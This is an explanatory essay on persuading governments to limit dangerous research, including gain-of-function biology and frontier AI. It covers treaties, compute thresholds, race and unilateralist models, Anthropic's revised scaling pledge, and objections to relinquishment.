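# Persuading governments to regulate dangerous emerging technologies, and enforcing limits on research

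## What restricting research means, and what has been tried

Most scientific research poses little danger to anyone outside the laboratory. A small part of it can bring large benefits and also, through accident or misuse, harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war. Since the 1940s scientists, officials and campaigners have argued that governments should limit such research, and that they should do so by international agreement, because both the knowledge and the harm cross borders. The argument began with nuclear physics, reached biology in the 1970s and now extends to artificial intelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, counted regulation among the more promising medium-term answers to the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. A decade later Scher, Abecassis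 and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, went as far as drafting a treaty. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" for AI in general, a much wider sense.)

A research restriction is any rule that limits what research people may do, limits who may do it, or requires supervision. The mildest restrictions require a committee to review a proposal before work starts, and the most severe ban the research outright.

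### Two cases of dual-use research

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Taken literally, this covers much of chemistry, biology and computing, so officials use a narrower definition. *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, gives the 2012 US definition. It covers life sciences research that can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply, with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

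The best-known example concerns H5N1 bird flu. The virus seldom infects people and does not naturally spread between them through the air, but it is dangerous to those who catch it. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* (Swazo, 2013) reports that laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases by January 2012, of which 340 were fatal. Some virologists think the true death rate is much lower, since mild cases go uncounted. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists commonly use as stand-ins for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin and Tokyo worked on a hybrid of H5N1 and another flu strain, H1N1.

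Many influenza researchers had believed that H5N1 might be structurally unfit to spread among mammals. The experiments ruled that out, which helps anyone deciding whether to prepare vaccines. But the altered virus might escape, or somebody might copy the method, and people disagreed about how bad that would be. Fouchier pointed out that none of the seven ferrets infected through the air died or came close to death, although all six that received the virus directly into the windpipe did.

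A new way of training AI makes a less obvious case. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes how the Chinese company of that name taught a language model to reason without showing it worked examples by humans. For each question the model produced 16 answers. A simple program gave each answer a reward $r_i$ for a correct final result and for proper formatting, and paid no attention to the reasoning in between. The training procedure then compared every answer with the other 15:

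$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training made answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If all 16 answers are properly formatted and four are correct, each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a rare success has a large effect on the model. During training, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

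Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, has since moved well beyond that result, but the example still illustrates the difficulty. The method needs only tasks whose results a program can check, and the company found strong performance in programming, biology and chemistry as well as mathematics. Better reasoning can help someone design a vaccine or plan a cyberattack. A reviewer could name the dangerous outcome of the ferret experiments in advance, but the training method produces a general ability that people can use for many purposes. The US definition does not cover it because that definition is limited to the life sciences and to direct misapplication.

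### Why most treaties govern the later stages

Research produces knowledge. Development turns that knowledge into a working design, production makes the product in quantity, and use puts it into the world. Most arms and environmental treaties restrict the last three. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is typical. It bars states from developing, producing, stockpiling, or otherwise acquiring or retaining biological agents or toxins, except for peaceful purposes (Wilson 2012, *Emerging Technologies*). Research is not on that list, and the exception covers most laboratory work on dangerous organisms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty goes further and affirms a right to peaceful nuclear research. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals limits production and consumption but allows for laboratory uses.

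There are practical reasons for this. A vaccine project and a weapons project may use the same strains and equipment, and the difference becomes clear only when someone starts filling munitions. Factories and stockpiles are also easier to find and count than experiments. And a government loses much less by giving up a weapon than by giving up a field of science, along with the medicines and industries that might come from it.

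In both of the cases above, the stages overlap. Fouchier's experiment showed that an airborne H5N1 was possible by making one. A training run that tests a new method also produces a working model, and DeepSeek put its models on the internet for anyone to download. A rule that applies only from the production stage comes late in such fields, which is the main reason people now propose restricting the research itself.

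### From review to ban

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) combines several degrees of restriction. It mainly covers dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways (such as raising its transmissibility or changing which hosts it can infect) and that could have serious consequences for society. The ferret experiments would very probably qualify as dangerous gain-of-function research.

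Review is the mildest measure. Under the policy, scientists must assess their own proposals and certify the result in writing. If a project might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, a committee of at least five people at the institution weighs its risks against its benefits. An independent national body then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, within 90 days where practicable. The review can end in approval, and often it only changes the design of the experiment.

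Funding conditions are a stronger constraint, at least on those who need the money. The oldest example in biology is the guidelines on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced them nearly fifty years ago (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). They are a term of every NIH award and apply to NIH-supported institutions that do such work. NIH has proposed replacing them with a policy on biohazards in general, which would also be a condition of funding (NIH 2026).

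A funding rule doesn't stop research paid for with other money. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the July policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research, but the policy prohibits only federal funding for it. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping the research at every US entity would require further legislation. The policy strongly encourages companies that take no federal money to follow equivalent procedures, and warns that those that don't may lose federal grants and contracts later.

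Licensing closes that gap because everyone who wants to do the work must get permission, whoever funds it. Fouchier's laboratory held a Dutch government permit for its virus research. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues also has a licensing tier. It measures training by compute, the computing power that goes into an AI system, counted in total arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers would need approval and monitoring for any training run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

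Publication control lets the experiment go ahead but limits who learns how to repeat it. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to withhold the details of the H5N1 papers. Wilson notes that the journals complied although the board had no formal power over them. But after seeing revised manuscripts in March 2012, the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's, according to Swazo, and both appeared in full by June.

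A moratorium is a temporary halt, voluntary or legal, to a defined kind of research. During the same dispute, the flu researchers announced a voluntary pause of 60 days, but it lasted until January 2013. The U.S. Government policy keeps a compulsory moratorium on federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the new reviews.

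A ban has no end date. Relinquishment goes further and gives up a whole line of technological development. In practice, a long moratorium can differ little from a ban. Scher and colleagues would prohibit all training above $10^{24}$ FLOP and restrict research on better algorithms until superintelligence can be built safely, which they think could take decades. By their estimate, DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so their proposal would prohibit a new run of that size.

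### What a treaty adds to national law

All these measures can be written into one country's law, and most are, but national law stops at the border. Wilson gives the example of Richard Seed, a physicist who wanted to clone a human being and said he would go to Mexico or Japan if American law stopped him. This kind of move, from a place that restricts research to one that still allows it, is called relocation. States can also take advantage of differences in restrictions by free-riding, which means benefiting from the safety that other countries' restraint provides without restricting their own research.

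A treaty addresses both problems by having governments promise each other the same restraint. It gives them a common definition of what they are restricting and, if it is well made, some means of checking on one another. Treaties usually bind states rather than scientists or companies, so each state must then pass laws for the people and firms under its control. A treaty binds only participating states, those that have accepted it. A non-participating state is one that never joined or has withdrawn. It is easy to make mistakes about which states participate. Wilson wrote that the United States had ratified none of the three treaties he reviewed, but it has been a party to one of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, since 1975. It has not ratified the other two, the Convention on Biological Diversity and its Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms.

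Joining a convention may also commit a state to very little. The biodiversity convention obliges parties to "regulate, manage, or control" modified organisms without specifying what a laboratory must do. Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* concluded that no existing convention dealt adequately with the risks of bioengineering.

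Verification is how one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. Enforcement is anything done to prevent, stop or punish a breach. The American funding policy has separate provisions for each. The national review body may verify compliance by auditing up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists declare their work harmless, and agencies may enforce the rules by cutting off an offender's grants and excluding it from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Internationally, one often exists without the other. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification mechanism, so a state that wanted to punish a violation would first have to establish by other means that one had occurred. In other cases, inspectors find a breach but no government is willing to act on it.

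### The record so far

The table lists seven cases. Heritable genome editing, in the sixth row, means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change.

| Case | What the rules restrict | Means | Who stayed outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Acquisition by states that had none before 1967 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), with inspections | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
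| Biological weapons | Development, production and stockpiling | Biological Weapons Convention (1972), without formal verification | Among others, Israel, which never signed, and Egypt, which signed but did not ratify |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | The riskiest experiments; containment rules for the rest | Scientists' voluntary moratorium and the Asilomar conference, then NIH funding conditions | Laboratories without NIH support, unless they chose to comply |
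| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Production and consumption | Montreal Protocol (1987), with phase-out schedules and trade limits | No UN member state |
| Chemical weapons | Development, production, stockpiling and use | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), with declarations and inspections | Egypt and North Korea never signed; Israel signed but did not ratify |
| Heritable human genome editing | Pregnancies from edited embryos; in some countries the laboratory work too | National laws and a European convention (1997); no worldwide treaty | States outside the European convention, though many have their own bans |
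| Frontier AI | No research, under any binding treaty as of late 2026; Scher and colleagues propose limits on training and algorithms | Draft treaty only | No treaty to join |

The four worldwide treaties in the table all restrict weapons or products. When people restricted experiments themselves, in recombinant DNA and in some countries' embryo research, they relied on professional agreement, funding rules and national legislation. None of these cases used a worldwide treaty to restrict research itself, as a treaty against a line of AI research would. The success of the Montreal Protocol, for example, is therefore only indirect evidence that such a treaty could work.

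Anyone who wants such a regime has four tasks. The first is to win governments over, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposal does not yet exist. The second is to define what the regime restricts by tying it to a control point, which is an input or step of research that a rule can act on, such as money, people, publication, materials or equipment. The third is to check compliance, which the Biological Weapons Convention largely fails to provide for, although most countries later joined it. The fourth is to deal with non-participating states, by bringing them in or limiting the harm they can do from outside.

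## Why one country's restraint may not be enough

Any government can restrict dangerous research in its own laboratories without waiting for other governments to act. People who want international limits therefore have to explain why national law would not be enough. They give four main reasons, each of which depends on an assumption that may hold for some technologies but not others.

### Harm that crosses borders

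A pandemic that starts in one country's laboratory kills people in many countries, while the patents, the prestige and much of the income from the research stay in that country. A government that counts only its own citizens' gains and losses will therefore accept more risk than all governments would if they decided together.

Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries, and one of them is considering a project that would earn it $30 billion. A disaster would cost each country $1 trillion, or $10 trillion in total. The host country breaks even at a 3% chance of disaster, because 3% of $1 trillion is $30 billion. The ten countries together break even at 0.3%. If the chance of disaster is between 0.3% and 3%, the host can expect to gain from the project even though the world as a whole can expect to lose.

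If the risk is 1%, the host earns $30 billion and bears an expected loss of $10 billion, a net gain of $20 billion, while the world as a whole is $70 billion worse off. If all ten countries run such a project, each earns $30 billion but bears an expected loss of about $100 billion, a net loss of about $70 billion. Every country would be better off if none had started. But a country that gave up its own project while the others continued would lose $90 billion instead of $70 billion. And if the other nine agreed to stop, the tenth could still gain $20 billion by staying outside the agreement.

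All this assumes that only the project's home country gains from it. If the project also brought $10 billion to each of the other nine countries, perhaps through a vaccine, the world would gain $120 billion for an expected loss of $100 billion, and stopping it would be a mistake. A lot of published science benefits other countries in this way.

The argument also assumes that the host's own share of the harm is small compared with its gain, which is least plausible for the worst disasters. If each country stood to lose $10 trillion, a 1% risk would mean an expected loss of $100 billion for the host, and it would stop for its own sake. A state that believed its research might cause human extinction would have a strong reason to stop even without a treaty. For such risks, the case for international limits depends more on rivalry and mistaken judgement.

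### Competition and caution

Wilson gives two reasons why rivalry matters. States may fear that rules binding only themselves would put their industries at a disadvantage, and countries rushing to develop a technology may put speed ahead of safeguards. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the second problem.

In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$, with every value between 0 and $\mu$ equally likely, and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. The larger $\mu$ is, the more the race depends on capability, and the harder it is for a team to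 win by skipping precautions.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when $e=0$, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when $e=1$.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same $s$, so each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than letting a rival win. The price is an extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the price:

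$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions. With $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, two teams are completely safe, but five teams choose $s = 0.4$ and so run a 60% risk of disaster. None of the five can do better by changing only its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu = 2$, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

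| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. For example, when enmity is $e = 0.5$ and the importance of skill is $\mu = 5$, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

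When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and it sets its safety at $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the runner-up and $e$ is the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% risk of disaster. It could be more cautious only if it were further ahead. Inspectors who reveal how close the rivals are could therefore make an unrestricted race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreement. They suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, and they would consider agreements that let teams take more precautions than the equilibrium allows.

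The disaster in this model harms everyone, so the race does not depend on harm falling on foreigners. Teams race because the first to finish takes most of the prize and cutting corners makes them meaningfully faster. The model has no customers, courts or governments, so a company whose unsafe product drives away customers or leads to lawsuits has less reason to race than the model's teams do. The percentages show how the incentives change and are not forecasts.

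Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, reasoned in much the same way when it dropped a pledge to pause its work if safety protections fell behind. In September 2023 it published a voluntary safety policy that linked the capability of its models to required protections. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed itself to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. It dropped that pledge in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company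 could slow down alone without regulators.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

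Anthropic replaced the pledge with a set of conditional promises. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. The first promise resembles the leader's choice in the race model, where caution lasts only as long as the lead. The second resembles a promise that states exchange in a treaty, except that nobody has promised anything in return.

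Anthropic (2026) made clear in an April revision that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but its summaries of the revisions up to May mention no return to the old pledge. The episode is good evidence that a voluntary promise to stop unilaterally is hard to sustain. It is weaker evidence that competition has made AI less safe, because the explanation comes from the company that wanted to be released from its promise, and the behaviour it feared from rivals had not yet forced the choice.

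### Many actors, each deciding alone

One country's restraint may not prevent harm even when every country cares only about the common good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a project that any one of several actors could carry out, such as releasing a gene-edited organism or publishing a dangerous result. Each actor estimates the project's value, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful project will therefore go ahead if just one actor overestimates its value badly enough, even though the average estimate may be quite accurate. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins it and pays too much.

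Let $p$ be the chance that any one actor wrongly judges the harmful project to be worthwhile, and suppose that the $n$ actors err independently. All of them hold back with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each actor independently has a 5% chance of going ahead with a project, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five actors, 64% with 20, and 92% with 50. So even if 20 governments each make the right decision 95% of the time, the project will probably still go ahead.

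Bostrom and colleagues derive $p$ from the size of the harm. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the project's true value is −1, each actor has a 16% chance of judging it beneficial, and with four actors the chance that someone proceeds is about 50%. More harmful projects are less likely to go ahead, because fewer actors mistake them for beneficial ones. The curse is strongest for research that is only moderately harmful on balance, where experts are also most likely to disagree.

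Real governments do not err independently, because they read the same journals, consult some of the same experts and watch what their allies do. If all 20 always reached the same verdict, the chance that someone proceeds would be 5%, the same as for a single government. If they formed four blocs of five, and each bloc decided as one, independently of the others, it would be 19%. The 64% is therefore too high wherever judgements agree for common reasons. But governments that share a mistaken assessment may all go ahead at once.

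Actors can also influence each other through fear, which raises the chance that one of them proceeds. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction, and decided to tell no one. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He told colleagues, which, according to Bostrom et al., set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. A race can therefore make the curse worse. If fear of the others raises each actor's $p$ from 5% to 10%, the chance that one of 20 proceeds rises to 88%.

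National law cannot solve the problem when several countries have the capability. It only passes the decision from scientists to governments, and the government with the most favourable view of the project is the most likely to allow it. A collective decision works much better. If five actors, each with a 16% error rate, took a binding majority vote, they would approve a harmful project about 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that at least one would go ahead if each acted alone.

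The voting rule matters because a single actor can also block something good. Bostrom and colleagues cite treaties that take effect only when every signatory has ratified them, and the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Suppose a treaty would benefit everyone but needs all 20 signatories, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing. The treaty then has a 64% chance of failing. The formula that supports deciding collectively therefore also gives a reason not to require unanimity.

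In theory, careful actors could avoid the curse without a treaty by demanding stronger evidence before proceeding. In one version of the model, where actors start with no general bias for or against projects, the best rule for two actors is to proceed only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54, and for four actors only if it exceeds 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues accept that ideally rational actors could avoid the curse this way, but they doubt that people can do the calculation, which requires at least a rough idea of how many others face the same choice.

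Bostrom and colleagues also concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries. Their paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers with access to them would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, starts from this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that earlier societies suppressed independent thought so heavily that the curse did some good. They think modern science has less protection against the curse because it rewards originality with prizes. That is plausible, but they offer no count of cases to support it.

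### Harm and knowledge that nobody can take back

Governments can't always wait for the first bad result before restricting research, because some damage can't be repaired. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, released a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and by the time the mistake was obvious, it was too late to keep them out of Australia.

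The same is true of knowledge. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy kept nuclear policy from proper public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publication did more harm than good, but no later law could have made the information secret again.

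Another invented example shows why irreversibility favours waiting. A project has an 80% chance of being safe and gaining $30 billion, and a 20% chance of losing $100 billion. Going ahead now is worth $4 billion on average. Suppose a year of study would reveal whether the project is safe, but the delay would cost $5 billion. Waiting is then worth $19 billion on average, because the government would go ahead only if the project proved safe. If the government could stop a harmful project early and limit the loss to $10 billion, going ahead now would be worth $22 billion, which is more than waiting.

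This argument holds only if the delay produces useful information and its drawbacks are acceptable. Sometimes delay can't produce that information, because the dangerous experiment is the only way to get it, as in Fouchier's work with ferrets. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example to patients who die before a treatment arrives.

Publication also increases $n$ in the formula above, because everyone who can follow a published method becomes another actor. Wilson described this happening in biology in 2012, when public databases already held large collections of DNA sequences and anyone could order custom-made genetic material for a few thousand dollars. A country that keeps its own scientists from publishing gains little if a laboratory elsewhere publishes the same result online, and an agreement signed afterwards comes too late to keep that result from spreading.

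### From the arguments to law

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, proposed requiring researchers in certain dangerous fields to submit their projects to a federal review board, which would forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. The board would take the decision away from scientists who stand to gain from their own experiments. But it would bind only people under American law, so it would not stop researchers from moving their work abroad.

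Wilson wanted a single treaty that covers bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI and can expand to include later technologies. He based it on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments can or should act against a serious hazard before scientists have established how likely it is. Existing agreements differ in how strictly they apply the principle. The UN climate convention of 1992 says only that states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing action. A World Trade Organization agreement allows members to restrict trade on health grounds while the evidence is incomplete, so each country can choose its own level of protection. The convention on trade in endangered species is stricter and requires its parties to act in the interest of conserving the species when in doubt. Wilson preferred the strict form because a disaster in the most lenient country would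 harm all the others.

Wilson's treaty would set up a body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society. If the available data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded the acceptable level, this body could require every participating state to regulate the technology or prohibit it until researchers had studied it further. (Wilson took the phrase from a European Commission document of 2000.) Developers would then have to rebut the concern before continuing. If no amount of research could establish how likely the harm was, the body could require safeguards against the worst case as long as these cost little, or restrict the work until someone showed how to contain it. For instance, it might ban the synthesis of certain highly lethal viruses until experts had proved that a vaccine worked.

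The design would address several of the problems above. All parties would follow roughly the same rules, which removes the advantage of lax ones, and governments could overturn the experts only by a majority or two-thirds vote, so no single state would have a veto. But the treaty's effect would depend heavily on what counts as "acceptable", which Wilson leaves to the experts, with advice from the public. A low threshold might stop valuable research on thin evidence, while a high one might delay action until after the dangerous result was public.

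An organisation would also have to draft such a treaty. Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, compared several international organisations and found none well suited to the task. They thought the best option might be a new body that would first study the technologies and later draft the text. They also warned of "treaty fatigue", since some poorer states lack the resources to administer more agreements and some richer ones dislike international law or its costs.

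In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI development, even without a new treaty. They reason that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that human rights law obliges states to protect life. Most experts agree that AI has some chance of causing human extinction, though they disagree about how large that chance is. Given the scale of the possible harm, the three lawyers conclude that states must act to reduce the risk despite this disagreement.

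The argument is weakest where it moves from a principle to a definite obligation. Wilson cites a count of at least twenty definitions of the precautionary principle, and under the mildest of them a government that does nothing breaks no rule. Many ordinary technologies also carry a risk above zero, so the argument needs some threshold like Wilson's. If Druzin and colleagues are right, campaigners could tell governments that inaction is already unlawful, which is a stronger position than asking them to act voluntarily. States would still have to agree on what the duty requires, since one could claim to meet it with safety tests while another thought that only a moratorium was enough.

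## The case against restricting research, and the replies

Even if states have a duty to reduce catastrophic risks, restricting research may be a bad way to do it. Many of the objections took shape in replies to an April 2000 article in the magazine *Wired* by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy wrote about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and intelligent robots. He thought they differed from older dangers because their products might copy themselves. An engineered plague, unlike a gun, can multiply without further help. Joy doubted that anyone could build defences in time, so he called for relinquishment, by which he meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He knew this was a lot to ask of scientists. "Truth cannot be the highest goal," he wrote, in a passage reproduced by Stanford's *Suggested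 Solutions*, a course-project page.

### Benefits lost or delayed

Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, agreed with Joy about the danger but rejected his remedy. The same technologies might grow more food on less land, supply cleaner energy and protect people from epidemics and asteroids. He thought research on ageing alone might save billions of lives this century. Since nature also threatens human survival, he suspected that giving up technology could be riskier over several decades than continuing with it.

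Hughes also pointed out that defence needs research. After the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. A country that had stopped all work on smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would have struggled to develop vaccines and detectors to defend itself against a state that cheated. A complete ban on such research can therefore leave the countries that obey it more exposed to those that don't.

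Whether a delay is worth its cost depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a new field will save a million lives a year once it matures, and that a restriction holds it up for one year. If a disaster would kill $N$ people and the restriction lowers its probability by $\delta$, the restriction saves more lives than it costs when

$$\delta N > 1{,}000{,}000$$

Sotala and Yampolskiy count a disaster as catastrophic if it kills at least ten million people. To be justified against a disaster that kills ten million, the restriction would have to cut its probability by more than 10 percentage points. For a disaster that kills a billion, a cut of 0.1 points would be enough. A delay of 30 years multiplies the deaths from the delay by 30. Justifying it would then require a cut of 3 points for the larger disaster, and no cut would be enough for the smaller one.

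Hughes's objection is therefore very strong against giving up whole fields, as Joy proposed, but weak against reviewing a small number of experiments, which delays few benefits. A halt to frontier AI lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues consider possible, is much closer to Joy's proposal, so its supporters have to show both that the danger is very large and that the halt would remove much of it. Hughes himself supported limits. He wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories, backed by economic sanctions and, as a last resort, military force.

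### Telling dangerous work from safe work

The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed a compromise he called fine-grained relinquishment, in which governments would ban some dangerous parts of a technology and let general work on it continue. He and Joy later agreed that the genome of the 1918 influenza virus should not have been published online, because they regarded it as a recipe for a weapon. In a joint 2005 article in the *New York Times*, they condemned the publication and called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit others like it. The 2026 American policy on gain-of-function research takes a similar approach and leaves most of biology alone.

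Narrow bans work only if someone can separate the dangerous part of a technology from the rest. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) doubts that this is usually possible, because the more powerful a technology is for good purposes, the more powerful it tends to be for bad ones, just as a knife that cuts broccoli easily also cuts flesh easily.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, gave the most detailed version of this objection for AI. They were building an open-source system meant to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), so they had a stake in the question, but they also knew the engineering. A ban on AGI research would have to exempt narrow AI, which handles particular tasks and was already running search engines, trading systems and military logistics. They asked how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or a cleaning robot would have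 to be before the law forbade it. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI and reached no definite conclusions. Parts of Goertzel and Pitt's own system also worked as narrow AI. They also asked how a government that banned learning algorithms in finance would stop a hedge fund programmer from secretly substituting one for the approved code.

They accepted that governments had slowed nuclear power. But in that case everyone knew what the rules covered, the technology belonged to a single industry, the economic loss seemed modest and the risk was immediate. None of this was true of AI. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Hughes also saw no clear line between safe and dangerous AGI research.

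A rule can avoid some of this difficulty by measuring something other than intelligence. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limits in compute, so an inspector would not need to decide whether a system was "general". The threshold would restrict some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones, but laws are often imprecise in this way, as when a speed limit applies to good drivers on empty roads.

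The larger problem is that a fixed threshold loses its force as methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halved every year. After seven years, a system that once took $10^{24}$ operations would take

$$\frac{10^{24}}{2^7} \approx 8 \times 10^{21}$$

which is below the $10^{22}$ at which the draft treaty begins to require approval. Its drafters therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms as well, and here they have no good answer to Goertzel and Pitt. Nobody can tell from a training method like DeepSeek's which of its many uses will matter most. Compute thresholds can cope with very large training runs, at least for some years, but they do not tell anyone which ideas are dangerous.

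### If only the careful stop

Even a well-written rule may restrain the wrong people. The American legal scholar John McGinnis argued that governments should fund research into safe AGI rather than regulate AGI development at all. Sotala and Yampolskiy count him among several writers who feared that limits in one country might encourage others to go faster, because the first to build AGI could gain an immense economic and military advantage. He also thought AGI would be much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons. The worry about rivals is common in American policy debates. The R Street Institute (2023), a think tank, described a flurry of hearings prompted by China's growing technological abilities.

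Goertzel and Pitt thought a failed ban might be worse than none. It would slow AGI a little, but it would also move the work from cooperative developed countries to "rogue nations" that might care less about ethics. They expected attempts at a ban to fail both before and after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that convinced the public that human-level AI was near. Before it, the benefits of ordinary AI would be too attractive to give up, and after it, diplomats would negotiate more slowly than engineers worked. No binding treaty on frontier AI exists, so their forecast has held up so far, but this is little evidence about whether a treaty would do harm if states did sign one.

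The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to McGinnis. The model contains no subsidies, but adding one is simple. Let $k$ be the speed a team loses for each unit of safety, so that its score is $c - ks$. The original model has $k = 1$. When no team knows anyone's capability, the equilibrium becomes

$$s = \frac{\mu}{k e n}$$

If publicly funded research halved the cost of precautions for every team, $k$ would be 0.5. With five fully hostile teams and $\mu = 2$, the risk of disaster would then fall from 60% to 20%, without anyone having to sign an agreement or admit inspectors. But every team would need access to the results, which is a reason to publish safety research even when rivals benefit.

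This is a good argument for funding but a poor one against restrictions. In the same model, an agreement that reduced the five teams to two would remove the risk entirely. Money also makes precautions cheaper only if researchers can discover how to make the technology safe before someone finishes building it, so if safety takes longer to work out than capability, a subsidy without restraint will come too late.

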